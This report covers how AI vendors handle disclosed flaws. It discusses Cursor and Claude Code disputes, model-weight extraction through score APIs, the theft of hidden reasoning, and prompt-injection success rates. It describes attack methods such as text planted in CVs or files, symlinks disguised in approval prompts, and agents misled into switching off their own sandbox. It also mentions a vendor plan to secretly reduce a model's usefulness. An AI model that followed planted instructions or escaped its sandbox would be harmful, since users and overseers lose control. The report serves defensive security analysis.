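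### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Even when a flaw can be fixed, secrecy may fail because someone else finds the flaw first. Anthropic gave this as a main reason for shortening its deadlines in November 2026. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers flaws that the company reports in other parties' software, not flaws that outsiders report in Anthropic's own models.

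| Step | Old limit | Limit for reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a flaw of high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Turning to a coordinator if the maintainer doesn't answer | 30 days | 15 days |
| Releasing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already exploiting | 7 days | 7 days |

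Anthropic argues that two assumptions behind the old limit no longer hold: that people repair software at human speed, and that nobody else is likely to find the same bug. AI models now help write fixes, and when one model can find a bug, someone using another model is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but it gives no rate.

The company will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws in a shared technical standard. The new limits do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, including those from the company's automatic scanner.

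Setting a deadline doesn't give maintainers the labour they need to meet it. When Anthropic announced its 30-day deadline for serious bugs, some of its serious reports were already more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had outlasted a limit three times as long as the new one. The most serious flaws will now get the least time, although a careless repair to them does the most damage. The curl team didn't rush out its fix for Tong's bug because it feared making such a mistake.

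### Whether secrecy still protects anyone

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, goes further than Anthropic. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), he explains why he used to tell new colleagues that they could ignore any feedback except a vulnerability report. The finder gave the team a rare insight and kept it private while the team wrote a fix, and in return the team owed the finder a prompt answer and credit.

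Valsorda thinks this exchange has lost most of its value. He argues that language models now find bugs about as well as almost any security researcher, and that both maintainers and attackers can run them, so attackers don't have to wait for an announcement. The scarce skill is telling real flaws from false alarms, and a stranger's report helps little with that.

The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, take a similar view in their rules. They tell reporters to treat any bug found with AI as public from the start, because several researchers tend to find the same bug within a single day, according to Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*. The reporter posts the fix publicly, where automatic tests and reviewers can check it, but sends the code that triggers the bug only to the maintainers. Other bugs can usually be kept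 secret for up to seven days.

Stanley, the coordinator with the 90-day maximum, was also tempted to give up on embargoes for AI-found flaws. Coopersmith quotes him in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) and adds that the developers of several widely used internet name servers seem to agree.

In September 2026, the security company Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven AI coding agents that let a project's settings file run an attacker's commands. Five of the eight reports had come back as duplicates (paddo, 2026, *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*), so someone else had already reported those flaws, but this doesn't show that any attacker had found them. Four of the eight flaws remained unpatched at publication (The Hacker News, 2026, *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents*).

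Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml, posted a fix for a flaw in public and about ten minutes later noticed what he believes was an attempt to exploit the same flaw on his website (Madhavapeddy, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security*). His own AI agent had needed less than a minute to build a working attack. He concludes that a rough idea of where to look is now enough to find a flaw.

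His website logs are weaker evidence than they seem. The flaw was of a common type, and automatic scanners try common attacks on websites all day, so the timing might have been a coincidence. The fix was also already public, so the logs bear on how quickly attackers read fixes rather than how easily they discover secret flaws. His experience with his own agent is stronger evidence, because the agent found related flaws from the general subject alone. In an older experiment he cites, a GPT-4 agent exploited 87 per cent of 15 known flaws when it had their public descriptions and 7 per cent when it didn't. Today's models are far stronger, so keeping descriptions secret probably makes much less difference now.

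*Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) sets out Red Hat's defence of coordination, arguing that the speed of AI doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (2026) makes the same case in Spanish at more length. After a flaw is found, specialists still have to confirm it, judge its real effect, write a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves, and they won't share what they know unless they trust one another.

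The trust that embargoes depend on is fragile. In November 2026, a veteran security researcher who writes as Space Rogue complained that another company had published a serious flaw about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. His employer had been using the embargo period to prepare protection for its customers. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026), he calls an embargo an agreement between people trying to solve a problem before criminals exploit it, and admits that vendors often drag their feet.

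Valsorda and Red Hat disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think checking and repairing flaws is now the hard part. Valsorda mainly asks whether attackers already know about a flaw, while Red Hat focuses on whether defenders will be ready on the day of release. Even if a few attackers have found the flaw, a coordinated release can stop thousands more from using it before customers have a patch.

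Valsorda also concedes in a footnote that not everyone can run the best models yet, and guesses that freely available ones will catch up in one to three months. His own estimate implies that defenders have a head start of roughly 30 to 90 days on flaws that only the newest models can find, which is about the range between Anthropic's new limit for serious flaws and its old one.

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, tested both views in 2026. The security company Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. Despite this rediscovery, the people involved thought it worthwhile to coordinate their response, which took two months (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*). Maintainers and researchers tested the fix, hosting companies and Linux distributors prepared for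 it, and governments received a warning.

OpenAI has used that experience to propose a procedure for handling critical flaws in widely used software. The group handling a flaw would reconsider its timetable if attackers began exploiting it, if details leaked, if a public patch revealed the flaw, or if slow repairs increased the danger. OpenAI hasn't settled how long flaws should stay secret and has asked maintainers and operators for their views. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more multi-party disclosures like this as finders use AI to examine the same basic code.

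Most of this evidence concerns faults in code, so it applies directly to the software around a model, such as a coding agent's handling of project files. There is less evidence on how soon people rediscover flaws in a model's behaviour, but some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and anyone testing one of those models might find them. Vendors of hosted models don't have to worry about attackers studying a patch that customers haven't installed yet.

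### Seven months without a public fix

In the dispute over Cursor, an AI coding assistant, the vendor didn't announce a fix even though one was plainly possible. The flaw, which didn't involve the language model, was in how Cursor looked for Git, a standard tool for managing code, on Windows. Cursor searched several places, including the project folder the user had opened. If someone had hidden a malicious program disguised as Git in that folder, Cursor could run it without asking the user.

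Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, found the flaw on 15 December 2025. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, it reported the flaw the same day to Cursor's published security address and got no confirmation. Cursor's head of security later explained that an automatic step had failed and invited Mindgard to resubmit through HackerOne, the bug bounty platform. The report was first closed there as informative and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened it, reproduced the fault and passed the details to Cursor. Mindgard says its further messages went unanswered.

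It published the flaw on 14 July 2026, 211 days after first reporting it. Under the usual 90-day limit, it could have published in mid-March. The post also told Windows users how to protect themselves in the meantime, such as by opening unfamiliar projects only in an isolated environment. Giving users that advice openly before publication would have revealed that something was wrong.

This account comes from Mindgard, which benefits from publicity about AI flaws, and some of it is careless. Mindgard says in one place that Cursor released more than 197 versions during the delay and in another that it released more than 70, and doesn't explain the difference. But in its reply, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor confirmed the central facts, acknowledging that it had judged the vulnerability report out of scope and had failed to tell the researcher in good time.

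Cursor defended the judgement itself, saying that customers decide which projects to open and that a setting called Workspace Trust could restrict unfamiliar ones. It also said the attack worked only on Windows, and only if the malicious program was already in the folder. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* replies that developers open strangers' projects every day to inspect them, and that Cursor leaves Workspace Trust off by default. It adds that the makers of several other tools had already fixed the same kind of flaw.

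Mindgard has the better argument. A customer can't take responsibility for a decision that the software never presents. A company may also decline to pay for a report and still repair the flaw, as Cursor eventually did. In August 2026, it announced that it had changed how its software finds Git and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

It's less clear when Cursor repaired the flaw. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, reports that Cursor patched it shortly before Mindgard published, and a Cursor spokesperson reportedly gave the date as 13 July, the day before. But an earlier company statement, quoted in It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*, said only that Cursor was "addressing this", and Mindgard maintained in a later post that there was still no fix. According to Mindgard's first post, the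 flaw was present in the latest version it had tested, but that version may not have included a late repair. These accounts therefore don't establish whether publication, or the prospect of it, prompted the fix.

Three days after publication, the flaw had a public CVE record. The security company VulnCheck, not Cursor, assigned the identifier. MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) credits Mindgard as the finder and includes CISA's assessment that a demonstration of the attack existed and that the technical impact was total.

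An unannounced repair doesn't help customers who need proof of it. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer wrote that their security team had suspended use of the product when news of the flaw broke. The customer's own tests suggested that the flaw was gone, but in most security reviews, a press report can't replace a statement from the vendor. Cursor replied that the criticism was fair and that it would work on how it communicates.

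### A fast repair that Cursor didn't announce

Cursor handled another flaw from the same summer in the opposite way. Manifold Security reported on 20 July 2026 that Cursor's command-line agent could run a project's commands before asking the user whether to trust the project. Cursor released a fix in three days. Six days after that, it closed the report as "informative", a label for reports with no security impact, and it published no advisory, according to *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026).

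According to Manifold, Cursor gave two reasons: the user first had to open a project that an attacker controlled, and the report hadn't shown a way around Workspace Trust. Manifold answered that the product is meant for opening other people's projects. An earlier Cursor flaw had also required the user to open an attacker's project, and it received a CVE identifier and a severity score of 8.8.

Cursor repaired the code during the period of secrecy, but customers who hadn't updated weren't told to do so, and the July list of changes didn't include the new version. When Manifold published on 10 August, it also reported that the commands still ran outside the sandbox, a restricted area meant to contain them, even if the user had switched it on. The label "informative" can therefore keep customers from learning that they need a repair and that the repair left a problem unsolved.

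### Reports that arrive faster than people can read them

Some vendors miss deadlines because they receive more reports than they can check. Suppose a team can check ten reports a week and receives thirty. Its backlog grows by twenty a week and reaches 200 after ten weeks. If the team takes reports in order, it won't read the next one to arrive for 20 weeks, or 140 days. Even if that report describes a critical flaw, the 90-day deadline will have passed 50 days earlier.

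A flood of invalid reports can lead a company to refuse valid ones too. In October 2026, Google suspended most of its open-source bounty programme, which had paid for flaws in widely used projects such as Go. The programme no longer accepts any new reports of product flaws in those projects (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google sends finders to its other programmes and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Earlier in 2026, the curl team closed its reporting channels for a month.

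Embargoes add to the workload because every private report needs careful handling. Stanley wrote in April 2026 that his projects' procedures were "bursting at the seams". Bressers therefore welcomes curl's decision to take less serious reports in public. He accepts that a critical flaw left in a public list for months might help attackers, but thinks people should also ask what helps the volunteers.

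The Linux maintainers have shifted some of the work back to finders. A new reporter must send one report and wait until somebody confirms that it is in good shape before sending more. The maintainers also expect answers to their questions within seven days and will probably drop a report whose finder takes longer.

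## What repairing a model can and cannot do

An AI vendor can make five main kinds of repair before a flaw is published. They differ in how much of the flaw they remove and in what else they disrupt.

| Repair | What it removes | When users get it | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the software around the model | A fault in that software, often completely | When they install the new release, or at once on a hosted service | Usually little |
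| Restricting an interface | One route to the flaw | At once on a hosted service | Customers' programs that rely on the lost feature |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Attacks that the filter recognises | At once on a hosted service | Harmless requests that look like attacks |
| Further training | A share of the failures | With the next version of the model | The model's performance on ordinary tasks |
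| Withdrawing the model | All the risk from copies the vendor controls | At once on a hosted service | Everything customers have built on it |

### Changing the software around the model

DeepSeek Harness is a free tool from the Chinese company DeepSeek for running AI coding agents on a programmer's own computer. Its sandbox is meant to stop an agent working on untrusted files from writing outside its workspace. *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security firm OX Research found a way for an agent to switch the sandbox off. The agent could do this through the tool's control interface, which did not check who sent commands. To exploit the flaw, an attacker still had to get the agent to read text that would lead it to misuse the interface.

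DeepSeek fixed the tool on 27 August 2026, and VulnCheck published a CVE record on 8 September with a severity score of 9.4. As with curl, users could then check which version they had and install a newer one. The flaw was also easy to test. OX ran two sessions with the same settings and gave both the same command to write to a forbidden folder. The write succeeded in the session that had switched off its sandbox and failed in the other.

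The release removed only one thing that a misled agent could do, and did not change how readily a model follows planted text. According to the documentation for the affected version, the sandbox did not limit reading files or using the network, so an agent could have leaked a file without escaping it.

A vendor can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation. Anthropic tested its Claude Fable 5.1 model, released in September 2026, in simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately in 60 per cent of them without a system prompt and in 94 per cent with the prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The margins of error were 14 and 7 percentage points, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain. In a separate test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, the model refused none without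 the prompt and 0.34 per cent with it.

Changing a system prompt is a quick repair. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, Anthropic dealt with most of the model's child-safety weaknesses by updating its system prompt and left changes in training to later releases. But that prompt protects only people who use claude.ai. Other companies use the model through its API, an interface for other programs, and have to write their own instructions.

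### Restricting an interface

Before a language model picks its next word, it scores every entry in its vocabulary. OpenAI and Google used to let customers see and adjust some of these scores, for instance to make a model choose from a fixed list of answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that these features leaked part of the model.

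The leak comes from the model's last step, which multiplies h internal numbers by a table of weights, W, to produce l scores. In one of Meta's LLaMA models, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096. However many sets of scores a customer collects, they vary in only h independent ways. With enough sets, the customer can therefore work out h, which gives a rough indication of the model's size, and a version of W that differs from the original only by a change of coordinates.

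With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer from two small OpenAI models for under $20. They saw no immediate practical consequence of exposing a single layer, but nobody had extracted such precise information from a commercial language model before.

The researchers told the affected companies before publishing and listed possible repairs, most of which would have drawbacks for customers. Removing the feature that lets customers adjust the model's word scores would stop the attack, but customers could no longer use it to control the model's answers. Letting customers ban words without promoting others would preserve some of those uses. Adding noise to the scores could make the model less useful. Limiting the number of queries would require the provider to track what all its customers ask, which threatens their privacy. If the provider only stopped customers from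 seeing and adjusting scores in the same query, the attack would still work but cost about ten times as much.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive, and neither had to retrain a model.

Providers closed a similar leak in 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers usually hide it from customers. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to extract this hidden text. The researcher Green had disclosed the underlying weakness in May and said the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. The paper's team later sent the providers full technical details, and all of them acknowledged the report. Afterwards, the team could no longer carry out the same attacks.

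By then, the team had recovered 182 passwords and other credentials from reasoning records that people had posted in public datasets. It deleted them, but anyone else who had used the method earlier could have kept what they found, and changing the interface can't undo that.

### Filtering inputs and outputs

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A vendor can add or adjust one without changing the main model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters passed requests on some topics, such as cybersecurity, to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the filters conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. It said they would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in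 under 5 per cent of sessions on average.

The next version made it possible to measure how much safeguards reduce performance, because Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because its cybersecurity filters interfered with unrelated work. In Anthropic's own tests, paddo adds, every successful attack ran on the weaker model to which the filters had redirected the request. So a filter that avoids one danger by switching models can expose the user to another.

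### Training the model again

When vendors exclude a flaw because they can't fix it directly, they often mean that the model has no faulty line of code to correct. They can still train the model to fail less often. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, warned that such training might be expensive or even impossible, and might make the model worse at ordinary work.

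OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a more encouraging case, in which the company trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. GPT-Red earned a reward whenever it made a defending model fail, for instance by getting it to follow planted instructions. The defenders earned a reward for resisting and finishing their original task, so GPT-Red had to keep finding stronger attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

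On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. The success rate of one type of attack fell from more than 95 per cent on GPT-5.1 to less than 10 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and says the model did not become safer merely by refusing more requests. The work included training GPT-Red, which took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that kind.

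Retraining can also be fairly quick when the vendor hosts the model. In December 2025, OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection against the agent in its Atlas browser. The company trained a new version of the agent's model on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

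Outsiders often can't tell how much a round of training has achieved. Spring and colleagues noted, for example, that Apple released no details of the change when it repaired its Face ID models.

### Withdrawing the model

A vendor can switch off a hosted model for everyone at once. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. It did so because of a US government export-control directive, not a flaw in the models. Fable 5 returned in July.

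That disruption makes vendors reluctant to withdraw a model over a flaw. Dempsey and Grotto expected withdrawals to be more common with AI than with ordinary software. Musser and colleagues, including Dempsey, later predicted that if a full repair was impossible, developers and deployers would be more likely to leave a system online with a known vulnerability. A vendor can also withdraw a single feature, such as an assistant's permission to send email, and leave the rest running.

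### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Piao and colleagues compared prompt injection to SQL injection to argue that vendors should take responsibility for both. The comparison is misleading about repair. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database command and the user's text separately, so that the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C writes that language models do not separate instructions from data. For example, a job candidate might hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application. When a recruiter asks the model to judge the CV, it receives the request and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data or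 train the model to give the recruiter's words priority, but these measures only make the model more likely to treat the two differently. David C concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never have a complete remedy.

OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. Failure rates could still be very low, but a low measured rate can be misleading. Researchers have defeated most of the published defences they tested, including many whose designers had reported almost no successful attacks.

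David C therefore recommends limiting what a misled model can do. One simple rule is that a model reading something from an outsider should have no more power than that outsider. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email could then summarise it but couldn't open private files or send messages. Ordinary software can enforce this limit every time, because enforcement doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The limit makes assistants less convenient, since people often want them to read an email and act on it. If an organisation can accept neither the limit nor the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

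### How often attacks still succeed

The largest public measurement comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI companies and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user in its final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes were still accumulating at a steady pace when the competition ended, so the attackers had not run out of ideas.

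Attack success rates also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model used a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8 per cent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the success rate by the 200th attempt to 57.1 per cent.

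If each attempt had independently had a 17.8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79 per cent after eight attempts (1 − 0.822^8 = 0.79). The measured rate rose far more slowly, probably because some tasks were easy to attack and others took many attempts. An average success rate can therefore hide a few tasks on which the model fails almost every time.

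Newer models resist attacks better. Anthropic says it tested the browser extension it had released earlier against an attacker that combined many known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports an attack success rate of 1 per cent and calls that a meaningful risk. The Decoder reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In a more general test by Gray Swan, 2.0 per cent of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

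According to OpenAI's October figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections but only 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content such as emails (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one indirect attack in 35 still worked. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built around long office tasks, found successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits from such results, but they are consistent with OpenAI's own.

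### Checking a repair that works only most of the time

The curl team could confirm that its bug was gone by rerunning the script that had triggered it. If a model used to fail once in a hundred attempts, though, one clean trial is little evidence that it has been repaired. The tester needs many trials and can calculate how many with a simple rule.

Suppose the repaired model still fails at a rate p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

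(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | Possible failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
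| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A vendor that reruns a finder's example 300 times without a failure has been careful by ordinary standards, but the flaw could still appear 10,000 times in a million uses. The 129 browser scenarios without a failure are a good result, but by the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent.

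The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. That assumption is reasonable for honest users' medical questions, because the vendor can draw test questions from the same kinds of conversation. It fails for attackers, who search for inputs that make the model misbehave.

Suppose one message in a million reliably gets past a repaired model. A tester who tries 3,000 random messages will almost certainly find nothing and will correctly conclude that the average failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. An attacker whose program tries a million messages has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then send that message to every user, and nearly all of their assistants would fail.

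The measured rate of successful attacks therefore depends on the tester's skill, and a low rate can make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from the Gray Swan competition and compared human attackers with GPT-Red, both working against GPT-5.1. The humans found a successful attack in 13 per cent of the scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84 per cent.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their competition results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see more of the agent's work than a real attacker normally would. GPT-Red's results suggest that a stronger attacker could still exceed that bound.

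OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol call for the same caution. The model failed against only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red to train it, so a different attacker might do better. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that Google makes its test attacks as strong as it can because weak ones reveal little about a system's real susceptibility. Tests also go out of date as attackers learn. Gray Swan had run its competition six times by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

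### Hosted models and downloaded copies

OpenAI could give every Atlas user the retrained agent because people reach it through OpenAI's service. DeepSeek could publish a new release of Harness, but each user had to install it. The problem is worse for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can publish an improved version but can't recall the old files or stop people from copying them.

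Many of those copies now differ from the original. If a hospital has trained a downloaded model further on its own records, the developer's new version will lack that training, so the hospital has to repeat it and test the result before switching. It also can't assume that a mitigation designed for the original will work on its own copy. Musser and colleagues warned that both attacks and mitigations may transfer badly between versions that different organisations have adapted.

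Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the successful attacks on its own models and gave the full collection to government institutes in the UK and the US. They published 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen, a model that anyone can download, after checking that none of them worked on the closed models. Researchers can use the published attacks to test defences, but nobody can update every copy of Qwen already in use, so anyone still running that version is exposed to them.

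An advantage of a downloaded model for deployers is that it stays the same until they change it, while a hosted model can change overnight. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, users insisted that it had become less capable. According to paddo, outside testers found that the model was the same but that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had not made clear.

Anthropic also said in the system card for Fable 5 that it would make the model less effective at certain work on developing advanced AI, without telling users when this happened. It reversed the decision within 48 hours after strong criticism, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic could plan this change and reverse it so quickly because it runs the model itself.

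An unannounced repair to a hosted model can look like a fault to a company that has built a product on it. Suppose an insurer's claims service adjusts the model's word scores so that the model can answer only "pay" or "refer to a person". If the provider disables score adjustment to stop model extraction, the service may fail at once, and the insurer's engineers will start looking for the cause.

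A change in a model's behaviour is harder to notice than an outage because the service keeps running. For example, a provider might train the model to ignore instructions inside documents, which is a sensible defence against prompt injection. The model might then also ignore a genuine note on a claim form asking the insurer to write to a new address, and some letters would go to the old one.

The provider can reduce this risk by announcing the change and keeping the old version available while deployers test the new one. But the old version still has the flaw, so a long changeover makes sense only for less serious flaws. Deployers can also keep a set of past cases with known correct answers and rerun them every day, so they may notice a change before their customers do.

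## How responsibility moves from vendors to deployers and users

When a vendor can't repair a flaw, or decides not to, the organisations and people who use the product must protect themselves or accept the loss. Vendors pass this risk on in five main ways:

- A vendor can write a threat model, which states the attackers and attacks it has designed the product to withstand, and leave the case out.
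- An approval prompt asks the user to allow an action, and the vendor can then treat the result as the user's decision.
- The vendor can state in its documentation that customers should run the product only in a trusted setting, such as a private network.
- A contract can cap what the vendor pays if the product causes a loss.
- The vendor can offer a mitigation that customers must install or switch on themselves.

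Each of these shifts in responsibility can be fair if customers know about the risk and can act on it. Disputes over AI coding assistants and the software that trains models show that one of these conditions is often missing.

### Six assistants and a disguised file

A coding assistant reads and changes files in a programmer's project and can run commands on the programmer's computer. Many programmers use one on projects that strangers wrote. Most assistants ask for approval before changing a file, which is supposed to let the programmer stop anything dangerous.

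In February 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz tested how an AI assistant handles a project containing a symbolic link, a file that stands in for another file elsewhere on the computer, so that writing to the link changes the other file. They gave a link the name of a harmless settings file and pointed it at the file that controls who can log in to the computer remotely. The project's instructions asked the assistant to edit the "settings". A user who approved that edit would have let an attacker log in without a password. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, describes versions of this flaw in six products.

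The assistants wrongly followed the link out of the project, and those that asked for approval showed the link's name instead of the file it led to. Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant, had the information the user needed but didn't display it. The model had written in its reasoning that the file was really a configuration file for the command line, but the approval prompt showed only the name "project_settings.json".

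Some of the other products gave the user no chance to refuse beforehand. Windsurf changed the file before showing the buttons to accept or reject the change, and Amazon Q offered an "Undo" button afterwards. Augment didn't ask at all. It also followed a link to a file of fake passwords outside the project and displayed the passwords in the chat.

| Product | Date of report | Response by 8 July 2026 |
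|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | Fix on 27 May, after 83 days |
| Google Antigravity | 26 February | Fix on 22 May, after 85 days |
| Cursor | 27 February | Fix on 5 June, after 98 days |
| Augment | 12 and 14 February | Acknowledgement on 24 February, no fix |
| Windsurf | 2 March | Acknowledgement on 23 June, no fix |
| Claude Code | 14 February | Rejection on 15 February |

Wiz describes the three fixes as prompt, although they took about 90 days, the customary limit. Amazon's fix reached most customers automatically. Users of Augment and Windsurf had no fix to install, and Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, could only suggest that they watch for updates.

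Wiz has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells a product that detects this kind of attack, and Google, one of the six vendors, owns it, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes. Wiz writes that a majority of the vendors chose to fix the flaw, but its table shows fixes from three of the six. Even so, no vendor it quotes disputes what the assistants did, although Anthropic disputed who was responsible for the problem.

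### Anthropic's reasons for rejecting the report

Anthropic told Wiz that the case fell "outside our current threat model" and closed the report as "informative". Users must confirm that they trust a project's folder before a session starts. In Wiz's scenario, the user had done so and then approved the edit. Cursor later used the same "informative" label for a flaw it had just repaired.

There is a reasonable case for this position. AppSec Santa (2026), a commentary site on software security, calls it defensible because when someone points an agent at a folder and gives it permission to write, the agent acts on that person's authority. Programmers also use symbolic links on purpose, for example to share one settings file between several projects, so an assistant that refused to follow any link would break ordinary work. The vendor also can't tell whether a folder contains the user's own code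 or a stranger's.

But the vendor could have shown the right file name without knowing any of this, because the program only had to look up where the link led. Someone who approves a change to a settings file hasn't agreed to change who can log in to their computer, and Wiz argues that such consent is empty. Asking users earlier whether they trust the folder doesn't help much either, since, as Mindgard told Cursor, programmers often open strangers' projects just to inspect them.

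Anthropic treated a similar flaw differently when no prompt appeared. According to an advisory reproduced by the security company Corgea, Claude Code could write through a link to a location outside the project without asking the user. Anthropic fixed that flaw and thanked the finder. The two decisions are consistent if the test is whether the user saw a prompt. Under that test, however, approving a prompt with a misleading file name counts as the user's mistake rather than a vulnerability, even though such a prompt protects the user hardly more than no prompt.

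Wiz found that later versions of Claude Code, from 2.1.173 onwards, looked up a link's true destination and warned users before writing to sensitive files. On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that, after an internal review, it had added the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Yet Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. If Wiz took its screenshots from that version, the warning didn't appear in the case it tested. Wiz doesn't explain the discrepancy in its post. In its original answer, Anthropic relied on the threat model and didn't mention a warning.

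The same argument came up in November 2026. A Korean news report, *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), describes a researcher's finding that Claude Code's VS Code extension still showed only the name of the symbolic link, although the command-line version now showed the destination. Anthropic reportedly replied that the approval prompt was enough protection and that the details shown in it were not part of the security control. It closed the researcher's report as informative too.

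The researcher asked why Claude Code requests approval for links at all if opening a folder means trusting everything in it, and found no such exclusion in the public rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. A link can arrive long after the user has trusted the folder, for instance if an attacker takes over a colleague's account and adds one to a shared project. Antunovic reports in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all remember a user's trust in a folder across sessions, and that each company closed a report about this without fixing it.

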